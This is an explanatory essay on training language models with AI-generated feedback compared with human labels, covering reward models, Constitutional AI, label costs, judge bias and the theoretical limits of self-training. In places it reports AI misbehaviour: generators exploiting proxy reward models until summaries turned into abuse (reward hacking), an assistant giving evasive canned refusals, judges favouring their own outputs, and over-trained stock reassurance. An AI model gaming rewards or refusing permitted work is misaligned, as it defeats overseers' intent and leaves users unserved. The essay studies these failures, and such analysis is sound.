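# Training data from model-generated feedback: how far it can outgrow human labelling, and what limits it

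## How models are trained on feedback, and what counts as a label

Language models acquire most of their knowledge by learning to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. That alone does not make them answer questions well, so developers then train the model using feedback on its own answers. At first people gave this feedback, and this method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because human feedback is slow and expensive to collect, developers increasingly have a language model judge the answers, sometimes the same model that is being trained. This variant is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

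A model can judge as many answers as its owner will pay for, so the number of training examples can grow much faster than people could label them, some say exponentially. Researchers disagree about how much this helps. Some think it removes the limit set by human labelling. Others think the judging model's own knowledge caps what training can achieve. Still others think the growth lasts only while something outside the model, such as a test suite or a proof checker, supplies a signal. Much of the disagreement arises because people count different things as "data".

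### From a prompt to a reward

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the task is to summarise a Reddit post. The poster has adopted kittens, found that the agency's foster home infected them with a parasite, and wants to know whether the agency owes a refund. The post is the prompt, and the model that writes the summaries is the generator. One summary mentions the agency's disclaimer about vet bills and a diagnosis of Giardia two days after the adoption. The other is much shorter and covers only the parasite and the owner's question about reimbursement.

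In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and this choice is the human label. The prompt, the two answers and the label make up a preference pair.

A preference pair covers only the two answers in it, and training needs scores for answers that nobody has read. So developers train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score *r*. The usual assumption, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set it out, is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

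P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Adding 5 to every score would not change these probabilities, so the reward model learns only relative quality, with no fixed score at which an answer counts as good.

In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the generator writes a new answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, an account of an early project of this kind, reports one million rounds of writing a summary and receiving a score. The associated dataset of human comparisons has about 92,000 entries, so ordinary RLHF already uses about ten machine-made scores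 for each human label.

A reward model can extend human labels only so far, because it is a proxy for what people want. When OpenAI's researchers optimised harder against theirs, their labelers eventually found the summaries getting worse. One summary, of a post by a 28-year-old considering taking up gymnastics, had become misspelled abuse.

(Some pipelines skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, adjusts the generator on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of each winner relative to its loser.)

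### Swapping the person for a model

Lee and colleagues replaced the human labeller with PaLM 2, a Google language model. This model is the judge, and its outputs are model labels. The researchers gave it instructions, the post and both summaries, and it wrote out some reasoning. They then read off the probabilities that its next word would be "1" or "2". These probabilities form a soft label, such as 0.6 to 0.4, which keeps some of the judge's uncertainty. The researchers repeated the procedure with the summaries in the opposite order, averaged the two results, and trained a reward model on the labels. The remaining steps were the same as before.

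The most visible change is the price. Lee and colleagues put a model label at $0.06 and a human one at $0.67. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the 2026 price of a model label at under a cent and that of a human label at a dollar or more, sometimes more than ten.

Less visibly, RLAIF also changes what the reward model estimates. Liu and colleagues describe it as replacing a person's probability of preferring an answer with the judge's. The reward model then learns the judge's preferences, and learns human preferences only to the extent that the two agree. On the kitten post, the judge chose the longer summary and called it accurate, although Lee and colleagues class its mention of Giardia as made up. When sampled with more randomness, the same judge chose the shorter summary and wrongly credited it with including the Giardia diagnosis.

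When a model replaces human labelers, the reward model is still a proxy whose errors the generator can exploit, and someone still has to decide what "better" means. For the summaries, the judge's instructions defined coherence, accuracy and coverage much as a briefing for human labelers would. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, people write a list of principles for the judge to apply. A pipeline can do without this kind of judgment only where an outside check exists, such as a known answer or a test suite.

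### What gets counted

"Data" can mean the prompts, the answers, the verdicts or the examples that end up being used for training. The numbers of each can differ by a factor of ten within one experiment.

Two well-documented cases show this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used human labels to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang et al., 2024) used a single model both to write answers and to score them. The minimum figures in the right-hand column follow from the second paper's settings, which discarded every prompt whose answers all tied.

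| | InstructGPT's reward model | Self-rewarding model, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 33,000, from customers and labelers | at least 3,964, mostly or wholly model-written |
| Answers | 4 to 9 per prompt | 4 per prompt, so at least 15,856 |
| Verdicts | a human ranking of each set of answers | 3 scores per answer, so at least 47,568 |
| Accepted examples | 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt | 3,964 preference pairs |

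The self-rewarding round produced about 4,000 or about 48,000 items, depending on the row. Counts in the InstructGPT column are also inflated, because one person's ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The ranking is a single piece of work, and the comparisons are far from independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons together as if they were separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they had to treat each ranking as one unit.

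People still supply some of the data. The self-rewarding experiment used 3,200 human-written examples of questions and answers, plus 1,630 examples of judging that a model wrote and the researchers kept only where the scores matched human rankings. More generally, Lambert reports that models now write most example answers, that leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that test sets and their correct answers still need people. The human contribution can be small. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes training a model to write grading checklists using three rewards: one for format, one from a judge, and one for ranking the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. Only the last is based directly on human comparisons.

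Because the raw number of labels can vary so much, label efficiency, the performance gained per human label, is a better measure. Suppose one team uses 10,000 human labels and raises its model's win rate by 20 points, while another uses 1,000 human labels plus 100,000 model labels and gains 15 points. The second team has about ten times as much training data and a smaller total gain, but it gains 15 points per thousand human labels, compared with 2 for the first team.

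Besides using model labels, developers can raise that figure by choosing more carefully what people label. In the formula above, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first answer wins. Other things equal, a pair on which people would split 95 to 5 carries about a fifth as much information as one on which they would split evenly. Liu and colleagues review methods that pick the informative pairs first.

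Deciding which human labels to count is difficult. Llama 2-Chat, a Meta model, wrote the new prompts for Yuan and colleagues, and Meta reports using more than a million annotations to align Llama 2. The figure of 3,200 includes none of these. A label efficiency that leaves out the labels used to train the helper models covers only the last step, and can look very high for that reason.

### Noise and bias

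Labels go wrong in two ways, and extra labels cure only one of them.

Suppose the longer answer is better in eight of ten preference pairs. A tired but fair-minded person labels all ten and gets two wrong, which could be any two. This kind of error is called noise, and it averages out. If five such people label every pair independently and the majority decides, the error rate falls from 20% to about 6%.

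Suppose a judge that always picks the longer answer also gets eight of the same ten pairs right. It makes the same two mistakes however many times it labels them, and a generator trained on its labels learns to write longer answers. This kind of repeated error is called bias. Both labelers agree with the truth 80% of the time, so we can't tell from the agreement rate alone which kind of labeler produced it.

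Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while model-made preference data have little noise but more bias. The claim about human data is fairly accurate. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every disagreement came from independent mistakes, each labeler would be wrong about one time in six. But Liu and colleagues point out that labelers also differ in expertise and values, and some of the disagreement presumably reflects those differences. Human labels can also be biased. OpenAI's labelers tended to favour longer summaries, so the generator drifted to the maximum permitted length.

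Lee and colleagues sampled several randomised verdicts from a model judge on each pair and averaged them. The average of sixteen verdicts agreed with people no better than the average of four, to within 0.4 percentage points, and both did worse than a single verdict without the randomness. If noise had been the main cause of disagreement, sixteen should have done noticeably better than four. The remaining disagreement was mostly error that the judge repeats, along with any mistakes in the human labels.

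Some biases can be corrected, but only after somebody has identified them. When researchers swapped the order of two summaries, the smallest PaLM 2 judge still picked the one in the same position 56% of the time, nearly always the second. The largest did so 18% of the time and usually favoured the first. Averaging the judge's preferences over both orders cancels this position bias.

### When generator and judge are "the same model"

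A natural worry is that a judge will share the generator's blind spots, or favour its style. How serious this is depends on how closely the two are related, and "the same model" can mean at least four things:

- The same weights, meaning the same learned numbers. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment one model wrote four answers, scored them itself, and supplied the pairs that trained its successor.
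- An earlier checkpoint, meaning a copy saved earlier in training. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments generator and judge started out identical. The judge then stayed fixed while the generator changed, so from the first update onwards the judge was the generator's past self.
- The same base model with different later training. For summarisation, Lee and colleagues also paired two versions of the smallest PaLM 2, one tuned to follow instructions and the other tuned on Reddit summaries. They declined to call this strict self-improvement.
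- The same vendor's family, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, which probably share much of their design and training data.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, add a relation that can hold between models from different companies, where one has trained on the other's outputs. They also tried to measure how much closeness matters. They trained small "student" models on text written by either GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5, had judges compare the students, and calculated by what percentage each judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of both judges' rates for that student. The excess was 23.6% when the judge had written the training text itself, 19% to 22% when the writer was a model descended from the judge, 8.9% when the judge was a close sibling of the writer, and 2.8% when the judge was an older relative of the writer.

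That gradient comes from only one student model and one pair of vendors. When Li and colleagues paired GPT-4o with Llama 3.3 instead, the same-model excess disappeared.

The senses are also hard to separate in practice. In a test on medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher, out of eight, than outside judges did, and their own answers 1.22 places higher. But the family average includes the judge's own answers, so it cannot show whether judges also favour other models in their family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) avoids this overlap by never letting a judge score its own outputs.

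### Labels that train and labels that measure

The same kind of verdict can serve to train a model or to measure one, and the two uses run into different limits.

Training uses many labels and tolerates noise in them, since the reward model averages over thousands of pairs. Bias is more harmful because reinforcement learning pushes the generator towards whatever the labels over-reward. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) argues that a judge's resistance to bias matters most where its labels train other models, which would otherwise inherit the bias.

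Measuring a model takes far fewer labels than training one. Yuan and colleagues compared their models on 256 test prompts, enough to estimate a win rate with a standard error of about three percentage points. People can supply labels on that scale, and Lee and colleagues collected about 18,000 human ratings to evaluate generators, including those they had trained on model labels. Bias in evaluation labels makes the reported result wrong without changing the model. If one judge both trains a model and measures it, part of the apparent gain may come from the model learning to match that judge's preferences.

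A reward model that predicts human preferences more accurately is not necessarily more useful for training. Lee and colleagues built two reward models from differently prompted judges. One matched held-out human preferences 77.9% of the time and the other 74.2%, but human raters preferred the summaries from the generator trained with the less accurate model, 59% to 41%.

The two uses can overlap. During training, Yuan and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and had Claude 2, an Anthropic model, compare each copy's answers with the previous copy's to decide when to stop. They did not train on these comparisons, but they used them to help choose which weights to keep.

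## The case that model feedback removes the limit set by human labelling

Human labelling is slow because a developer has to write instructions, recruit people, and wait while they read. The developer also has to pay them for every pair of answers they compare. If it changes its mind about what a good answer looks like, the existing labels still favour the old kind, and it has to collect new ones. Labellers also disagree with one another, as InstructGPT's did, so some labels conflict.

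Lambert notes that the cost of human labour stays roughly constant, while leading models get better at judging and the price of a given level of performance falls. In Lambert's view, models of the GPT-3.5 generation were too unreliable to supervise a training pipeline, and GPT-4 was the first able to judge. If the trend continues, each generation of models can supply the feedback for the next, and developers will no longer have to ration labels. People can then focus on saying what they want. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) hoped that AI supervision would let people concentrate on "a small amount of legible, focused, high-quality oversight".

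This claim is only about how many human labels training needs, so people could still matter in other ways. Bai and colleagues write that they do not aim to remove human supervision entirely. Their hope also depends on the judge keeping up with the ability of the model it supervises and staying aligned with what people intend. Lambert, who supplies much of the evidence for the optimistic view, still expects that model feedback "will never fully replace human data".

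### Constitutional AI

Anthropic trained an earlier assistant on human labels to be both helpful and harmless, but it also learned to be evasive, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. Once a user raised something objectionable, the assistant could get stuck giving canned refusals for the rest of the conversation. The problem would have been hard to spot in the data, because nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and work out their combined effect.

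Bai and colleagues wanted to see how little human input would be enough, so they replaced every human label about harm with a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution.

Before training on model feedback, Anthropic's researchers tested whether models could recognise the better of two answers. They assembled 438 pairs, 217 of them new and deliberately hard. They compared reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels with ordinary language models, which judged each pair by answering a multiple-choice question. Larger language models did better, and their results improved further when they reasoned before answering. The trend suggested that models somewhat bigger than Anthropic's largest, which had 52 billion parameters (learned numbers), would match the reward models.

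In the first stage of training, a model corrects its own answers. Bai and colleagues started with a model that had been trained on human labels to be helpful only, so it complied with harmful requests. When asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended a made-up app called VeryEasyHack. They then gave it a fixed instruction to identify what was harmful in its answer, and it wrote that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. They gave it another instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new version advised against hacking the wifi.

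The researchers wrote sixteen principles, each pairing a critique instruction with a revision instruction. Each prompt went through four rounds of revision, with a principle drawn at random for each round. The first round usually removed most of the harm, and the later ones changed little. The critiques were often wrong. For example, the fourth-round critique of an answer about shoplifting was that its frank discussion of illegality might be too intense for young children. Large models did almost as well without the critiques, but the researchers kept them because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

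In the second stage, a judge replaces the crowdworkers. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful prompt. The judge reads the conversation, one principle drawn from another set of sixteen, and the two answers, marked (A) and (B). Under one principle, the judge should choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge's probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)" become a soft label, as in Lee and colleagues' later work. Soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones, probably because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated. When the judge gave an answer a 70% probability, that answer was right roughly 70% of the time.

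The judge was typically a pretrained model with no feedback training, so its information about harm came almost entirely from its pretraining text. The principle only determined which part of that information it applied. This is why a page of principles could replace tens of thousands of human labels.

When the judge reasoned first, it usually ended by naming a winner, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0% or 100%, and models trained on them gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues fixed this by clamping the probabilities, which meant moving any outside the range of 40% to 60% to the nearer end. (Clamping at 20% and 80% helped less.) Clamping keeps the judge's choice but removes most of its confidence. Under the formula for reward models given earlier, a label of 99% corresponds to a gap of about 4.6 between the two scores, and a label of 60% to a gap of only 0.4.

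The rest is ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model learned from model labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness.

### Where people remained in Constitutional AI

According to the abstract, the harmless assistant was trained "without any human labels identifying harmful outputs". The counts confirm this, but they also show that people did a good deal of other work.

| | From people | From models |
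|---|---|---|
| Prompts meant to provoke harmful answers | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Prompts asking for ordinary help | 135,296 | 0 |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 0 | 182,831 |
| Helpfulness comparisons | 135,296 | 0 |
| Extra prompts for reinforcement learning | 0 | 965,442 |

Models supplied 57% of the comparisons. Human-written harmful prompts and model-written imitations of them together produced about four labelled comparisons for each human-written prompt. People wrote only about 14% of the prompts used in the reinforcement learning stage.

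But the human helpfulness labels were also used to train the model that wrote the first answers, criticised them and revised them. Bai and colleagues expected that developers could eventually do without these labels too, by starting from a pretrained model and prompting it carefully and extensively, but they left that for future work.

Crowdworkers still tested the models, holding conversations with 24 saved versions and making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the models trained on AI feedback less harmful than those trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The models trained on AI feedback were also almost never evasive.

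This result makes the model labels look somewhat better than they were. When Anthropic collected the human harmlessness labels, it asked workers simply to pick the more harmless answer, which encouraged evasive answers. For the new tests, it told workers to prefer an answer that explained its objections over one that dodged. The testers therefore judged the model trained on the older human labels by a standard it hadn't been trained to meet. A fair comparison would have needed new human labels collected under the new instructions.

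Optimists about model feedback object to having to collect human labels again whenever the objective changes. Bai and colleagues list shorter iteration time as one of their motives, from "obviating the need to collect new human feedback labels when altering the objective". Anthropic had changed its mind about evasiveness, and with a model judge it could act on this by editing the judge's written instructions.

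Over-trained models became harsh towards users or padded their replies with stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". One model, asked whether white people are superior, correctly said no but then told the questioner that they were valued exactly as they were. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve. This required no new labels, but someone had to read the answers to notice the problem. Bai and colleagues also worry that needing less human feedback makes it easier for developers to release systems that people have not properly observed.

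### The same pairs with human and model labels

Constitutional AI changed both the labeller and the standard, so it cannot show how model labels compare with human ones. Lee and colleagues tested this more directly, using existing human-labelled pairs for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They had the largest PaLM 2 relabel the same pairs. For each task, they trained one generator on the human labels and another on the model labels, both starting from the smallest PaLM 2. Human raters then compared each generator's outputs with those of a supervised baseline, the same small model before any reinforcement learning.

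| | Trained on model labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate over baseline | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate over baseline | 63% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of answers rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |

Model labels worked about as well as human labels for summaries and helpful dialogue. In direct comparisons, raters chose the generator trained on model labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for dialogue. Model labels did clearly better on harmlessness.

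The adjustment for length matters because both trained generators wrote longer summaries than the baseline, and raters tend to prefer longer ones. Length accounts for more than half of the apparent gain on summaries, whichever labels the generator learned from. Adjusting for it makes reinforcement learning look less effective but hardly affects the comparison between labellers.

Lee and colleagues then replaced the large judge with one the same size as the generator. The smaller judge agreed with human preferences 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the large one. But the generator trained with it still beat the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the one trained with the large judge. That difference was not statistically significant, and after the adjustment for length both win rates were 59%.

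Such a poor judge did surprisingly little damage. One likely reason is that many of its mistakes came from position bias. The researchers averaged over both orders, so a verdict that depended only on position came out near 50-50, and a label like that teaches the reward model very little. Confident mistakes about content would probably have done more harm at the same agreement rate.

In a further experiment, the small judge replaced the reward model, scoring each new answer from 1 to 10 while the generator was training. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time, or 65% after adjusting for length. They also preferred them 60% of the time to summaries produced using a reward model and a judge of the same size. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scoring works better partly because a reward model learns from answers the generator wrote at the start, and becomes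 outdated as the generator changes. Scoring every new answer avoids this problem, but human labellers could not do it fast enough or at a realistic price.

For helpful dialogue, the judge in this experiment was the very model that the generator started from, and the trained generator still beat the baseline 66% of the time. Nobody stronger was in the loop. (Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model takes this further by repeating the cycle with an updated judge.)

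Adding human labels to the model labels did not help either. A generator trained on both beat the baseline 71% of the time, and one trained on human labels alone beat it 74% of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

This evidence supports the claim that a model label can substitute for a human one, at least on short texts that any careful reader can judge. But Lee and colleagues say that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment. The experiments also used model labels on the same pairs that people had labelled, so they test substitution but provide little evidence about the effect of increasing the number of labels a hundredfold.

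### What the money buys

The growth comes from the price difference between model and human labels, and estimates of that difference vary with what they include. Lee and colleagues estimate $0.06 for a model label and $0.67 for a human label, a ratio of about 11 to 1. The model price covers two readings of each pair, one in each order, at GPT-4's 2023 prices, with 830 input tokens (word fragments) and 61 output tokens per reading. The human price assumes 304 words of reading at Google Cloud's rate of about 11 cents per 50 words. Neither includes setting up the pipeline, training the annotators or hiring experts. At Lambert's 2026 prices, the ratio is 100 to 1 or more.

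The more recent *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of data at equal cost. It estimates that a human example costs $1.30, based on the reported cost of an earlier Anthropic data collection. A synthetic example cost about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summarisation. This included writing the prompt or conversation, writing both answers, and taking 32 verdicts from a judge, with the majority verdict used as the label. At these rates, $1,000 buys 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness examples.

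The researchers trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on human and synthetic data, at budgets from $100 to $1,000. At every shared budget, the synthetic data matched or beat every human dataset tested. To see whether human data would catch up, they spent $13,000 on 10,000 human examples. Training on these examples beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but did not do so on summarisation for any of them. Llama 3.1, for example, reached a summarisation win rate of 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data.

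With a budget of a few hundred dollars, synthetic data is clearly the better place to start, as Lambert also advises. It is less clear from the experiment why synthetic data wins. The synthetic examples contained different answers as well as different labels, and those answers came from a model that had already had instruction training, while the human summarisation data paired summaries from around 2020. Some of the 13-point gap on summaries may therefore be due to better summaries rather than the judge. A model also decided the win rates, although it agreed with two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other.

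Models trained on synthetic data made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars of spending, then plateaued. For one model, the most expensive synthetic dataset did worse than a cheaper one. Banerjee and colleagues think data quality caused this plateau, since all the synthetic data came from one small generator and one judge. Models trained on human data were still improving on helpfulness at the largest budget.

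### The objection that a stronger model did the work

Developers trained many open models of 2023 in two steps. They first fine-tuned the models on answers written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, then trained them on GPT-4's judgments of which answers were better. The second step noticeably improved the models, and developers credited the feedback. But GPT-4 was also a better model than GPT-3.5, so its judgments may have indirectly transferred its capabilities to the models trained on them.

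Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, compared training on GPT-4's feedback with fine-tuning on answers GPT-4 wrote, using the same set of user prompts and several base models. For most models first fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers, feedback from GPT-4 raised win rates by more than ten percentage points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers, with no feedback stage, did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the example answers and judged the pairs, the feedback stage added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Anthropic's Claude.

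The same model, with the same instructions, supplied the training verdicts and scored the final answers. This should have given an advantage to training on its preferences, which makes the result more convincing.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible cause with a toy problem in which 100 possible answers are ranked by quality. A strong model's answers cluster around the 80th percentile, and a weak model's around the 40th. Training the weak model to copy the strong one brings it to about the 80th percentile. Training it on judgments between pairs of its own answers improves it much less, even if the judgments are perfect, because the pairs contain hardly any very good answers.

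They also point out that people find it easier to compare two answers than to write one, but a model may need more compute to compare them because it has to read both first. So putting a model in each role of the human pipeline may not be the best use of a strong model.

This objection does not apply to Lee and colleagues' experiments in which the judge was the same model that the generator started from. The generator still improved, although no stronger model was judging its answers. Constitutional AI is a similar case, since the answers, revisions and harmlessness labels all came from Anthropic's own models of the time. Stronger judges probably explain much of the progress of open models in 2023, but they cannot explain all the gains from model feedback.

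Sharma and colleagues do not apply their claim to human feedback, where people may recognise good answers they would never have taken the trouble to write. They also think model feedback could still beat copying if the generator sometimes produces very good answers and the judge labels them accurately.

The objection is less damaging on the question of human labelling than it first appears, because a developer who takes Sharma and colleagues' advice and copies GPT-4's answers needs no new human labels either. But copying requires a better model to copy. A company that already has the best model has to rely on the smaller gains that remain when judge and generator are equally able, or on some other source of information.

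### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic still uses the approach, although the constitution has changed a great deal. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) replaced the list of standalone principles with a document that explains the company's reasons. Willison's blog entry *Claude's new constitution* (2026) gives its length as over 35,000 tokens. According to Anthropic's announcement, also titled *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data: material that teaches the constitution, conversations where it might be relevant, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. The rankings serve the same purpose as the multiple-choice verdicts did in 2022.

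Anthropic says it made the change because explained values carry over to new situations better than rules do. Askell and colleagues give the example of a model that learns always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this does not serve the person. The model might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person it is talking to. The over-trained 2022 models had a mild version of this problem, in which stock reassurances that made sense in a few conversations spread to most of them.

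So human supervision now involves more writing and less labelling. The writing is no longer entirely human, because several Claude models contributed to the constitution. Anthropic also asked earlier versions of Claude and outside experts for feedback on it. Anthropic did not say in the announcement what share of Claude's training data comes from models.

NVIDIA has been more open about the quantities of data involved. For Nemotron-4 340B, the 2024 model usually cited, the company reported that models had generated over 98% of the data used for fine-tuning and preference training. People had annotated only about 20,000 examples.

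*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a more recent NVIDIA model. It lists about 7.2 million fine-tuning examples with model-written solutions for mathematics and competitive programming alone, most of them from DeepSeek's models and an open OpenAI model. For chat, NVIDIA took opening prompts from public collections of real conversations. GLM-5, a Chinese model, wrote several answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best. GLM-5 also wrote the user's later messages, following conversation strategies that people had written, such as asking for clarification or challenging an assumption.

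The human contribution to a pipeline like this is easy to miss. People wrote the opening prompts, the competition problems and the conversation strategies, and they also influenced the judge. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which covers a smaller model in the same series, describes training a judge of this type on two collections of human preferences and some synthetic safety data. One collection came from a public website where visitors vote between answers from anonymous models.

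A figure like 98% is therefore a weaker measure of dependence on people than it seems. It counts examples, so a human preference that helps train a judge counts only once, even if the judge then selects thousands of answers.

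## The case that the judge's own knowledge sets the ceiling

A judge can label millions of answers, but it computes every verdict from the same weights. Its only other inputs are its instructions, the prompt and answers it is judging, and some random numbers if the developer samples the verdict. The argument is that extra verdicts therefore cannot contain facts about what people want, or about what is true, that were missing from the weights or these inputs.

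Suppose a company wants to know which of two options its customers prefer for each of 1,000 design choices. The judge guesses right on 800 of them, and its weights contain no other information about these preferences. Settling a question with two equally likely answers takes one bit of information, and a guess that is right 80% of the time provides about 0.28 bits. Asking the same judge again adds no information because it repeats the same errors.

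### What the data processing inequality rules out

The general version of this argument rests on a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. In plain words, if you know about something only through a report, then no copying, summarising or rewriting of the report can be expected to give you more information about the thing than the report itself contained. Formally, if X affects Z only by way of Y, then

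I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, consider a model that writes its own training data. Let X be the capability the model is trying to acquire. In each round, the current weights generate data, and training combines the old weights and the data into new weights. The data depend on X only through the old weights, so the new weights cannot hold more information about X than the old ones did. This holds for any training method and any amount of data.

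The proof assumes that neither step uses any signal about X besides the current weights. Wang and colleagues name external data and checks against known answers as signals that break this assumption, but less obvious ones do too. In Constitutional AI, one such signal is the set of principles, which people wrote and revised. Prompts from real users carry some information about what people want. A separate judge adds any knowledge the generator lacks, as GPT-4 did for models trained on GPT-3.5's answers. Few published pipelines strictly meet the assumption, although the extra information may be small.

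The inequality implies that a model trained in a closed loop can't reliably learn facts its weights don't contain, such as the result of a match played after its training data ended. A random change to the weights might produce the right result, but nothing in the loop would favour it over a wrong one.

The inequality limits mutual information, not accuracy. Mutual information measures everything an ideal reader could work out from the weights, which may be far more than the model's answers show. For example, a model that got every yes-or-no question wrong would score zero on a test, but anyone who reversed its answers would get full marks.

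### Information that takes work to reach

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, doubt that self-training alone leads to open-ended improvement, but they also warn against relying too much on the inequality. They give the example of a long list of zeros with a single 1 somewhere in it. The list determines where the 1 is, but someone who has time to read only part of it may not find the position. In a list of 1,024 entries, the position amounts to 10 bits of information. Reading half the entries yields 5.5 bits on average, and reading them all yields 10. Extra work makes more of the information usable, even though the amount in the list stays the same.

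*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess determine which moves are good, so in the theorem's sense AlphaZero learned nothing that wasn't already in the rules. But nobody can play like AlphaZero just by reading them. The paper proposes a measure called epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data.

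They also trained language models to predict the output of three very similar programs that each repeatedly update a row of cells by a fixed rule. The first program's patterns were so regular that the models soon had nothing left to learn. The second's output looked like noise, and the models made no progress. The third's had structure that the models kept learning as training continued. So computation can create useful training data, but a developer can also use the same amount of computation without producing any.

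Reasoning raises the ceiling for questions whose answers follow from information the model already has, as in chess or mathematics. It helps much less with what customers want or who won last night's match, because it can't settle those questions alone. AlphaZero could also use the rules to determine who had won each game, whereas a model judging its own essays has only its own judgment to rely on.

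### Sharpening

Zenil and colleagues show that a model trained to reproduce its own output can at best stay the same. To improve the model, the developer has to select among its answers, and can use the model's own verdicts to do so if it identifies good answers more reliably than it produces them.

Suppose a model solves a certain maths problem correctly 30% of the time, and judges finished solutions correctly 80% of the time. It writes 100 solutions, of which 30 are right. Acting as judge, it accepts 24 of those 30, along with 14 of the 70 wrong ones. That leaves 38 accepted solutions, 63% of them right. If the developer trains the model until its new solutions resemble the accepted ones, its accuracy rises from 30% to 63%. The model improves without anyone giving it new information, because training uses its existing ability to recognise right solutions to make it better at writing them.

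Whether a second round helps depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. If they are purely random, a second round would raise accuracy to 87% and a third to 96%. But if the judge accepts the same 14 wrong solutions every time, it would accept everything the retrained model writes, and its bias would cap accuracy at 63%. Lee and colleagues' experiment with averaged verdicts suggests that real judges mostly repeat the same mistakes.

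Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this process sharpening. It makes the answers with the highest self-reward more frequent. A self-reward is any score that a model can compute for its own answers, such as its verdict when prompted to act as judge, or how often the same answer turns up in repeated attempts. Their theorems use the simplest self-reward, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the whole answer, so a fully sharpened model would always give its most likely answer.

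A model may not give its likeliest answer, because it writes one word at a time and the likeliest first word may not begin that answer. Suppose 60% of a model's answers begin with "The" and then split evenly between three endings, while 40% begin with "It" and always continue the same way. Choosing the likeliest word at each step produces an answer with a probability of 20%, even though another has 40%. Searching for the likeliest answer can take an impractical amount of computation, but calculating the probability of a given answer is easy. Once one answer has more than half the total probability, choosing the likeliest word at each step always finds it, so training only needs to sharpen the model to that point.

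Sharpening has its own limit, which Huang and colleagues call coverage. A best answer with a probability of 30% turns up about once in three attempts, and one with a probability of 0.1% about once in a thousand. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that samples and scores answers needs a number of samples proportional to the average number of attempts it takes to produce the best answer. So a judge that would recognise an excellent answer is of little use if the generator almost never writes one. A method that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes need fewer samples.

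Huang and colleagues also tested the method by having small models write 50 answers to each question, then training them on the most likely answer to each. The accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a Microsoft model, rose by 19% on a set of hard maths problems and by 2% on school-level maths, relative to its usual word-by-word answers. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each training run, which inflates them somewhat.

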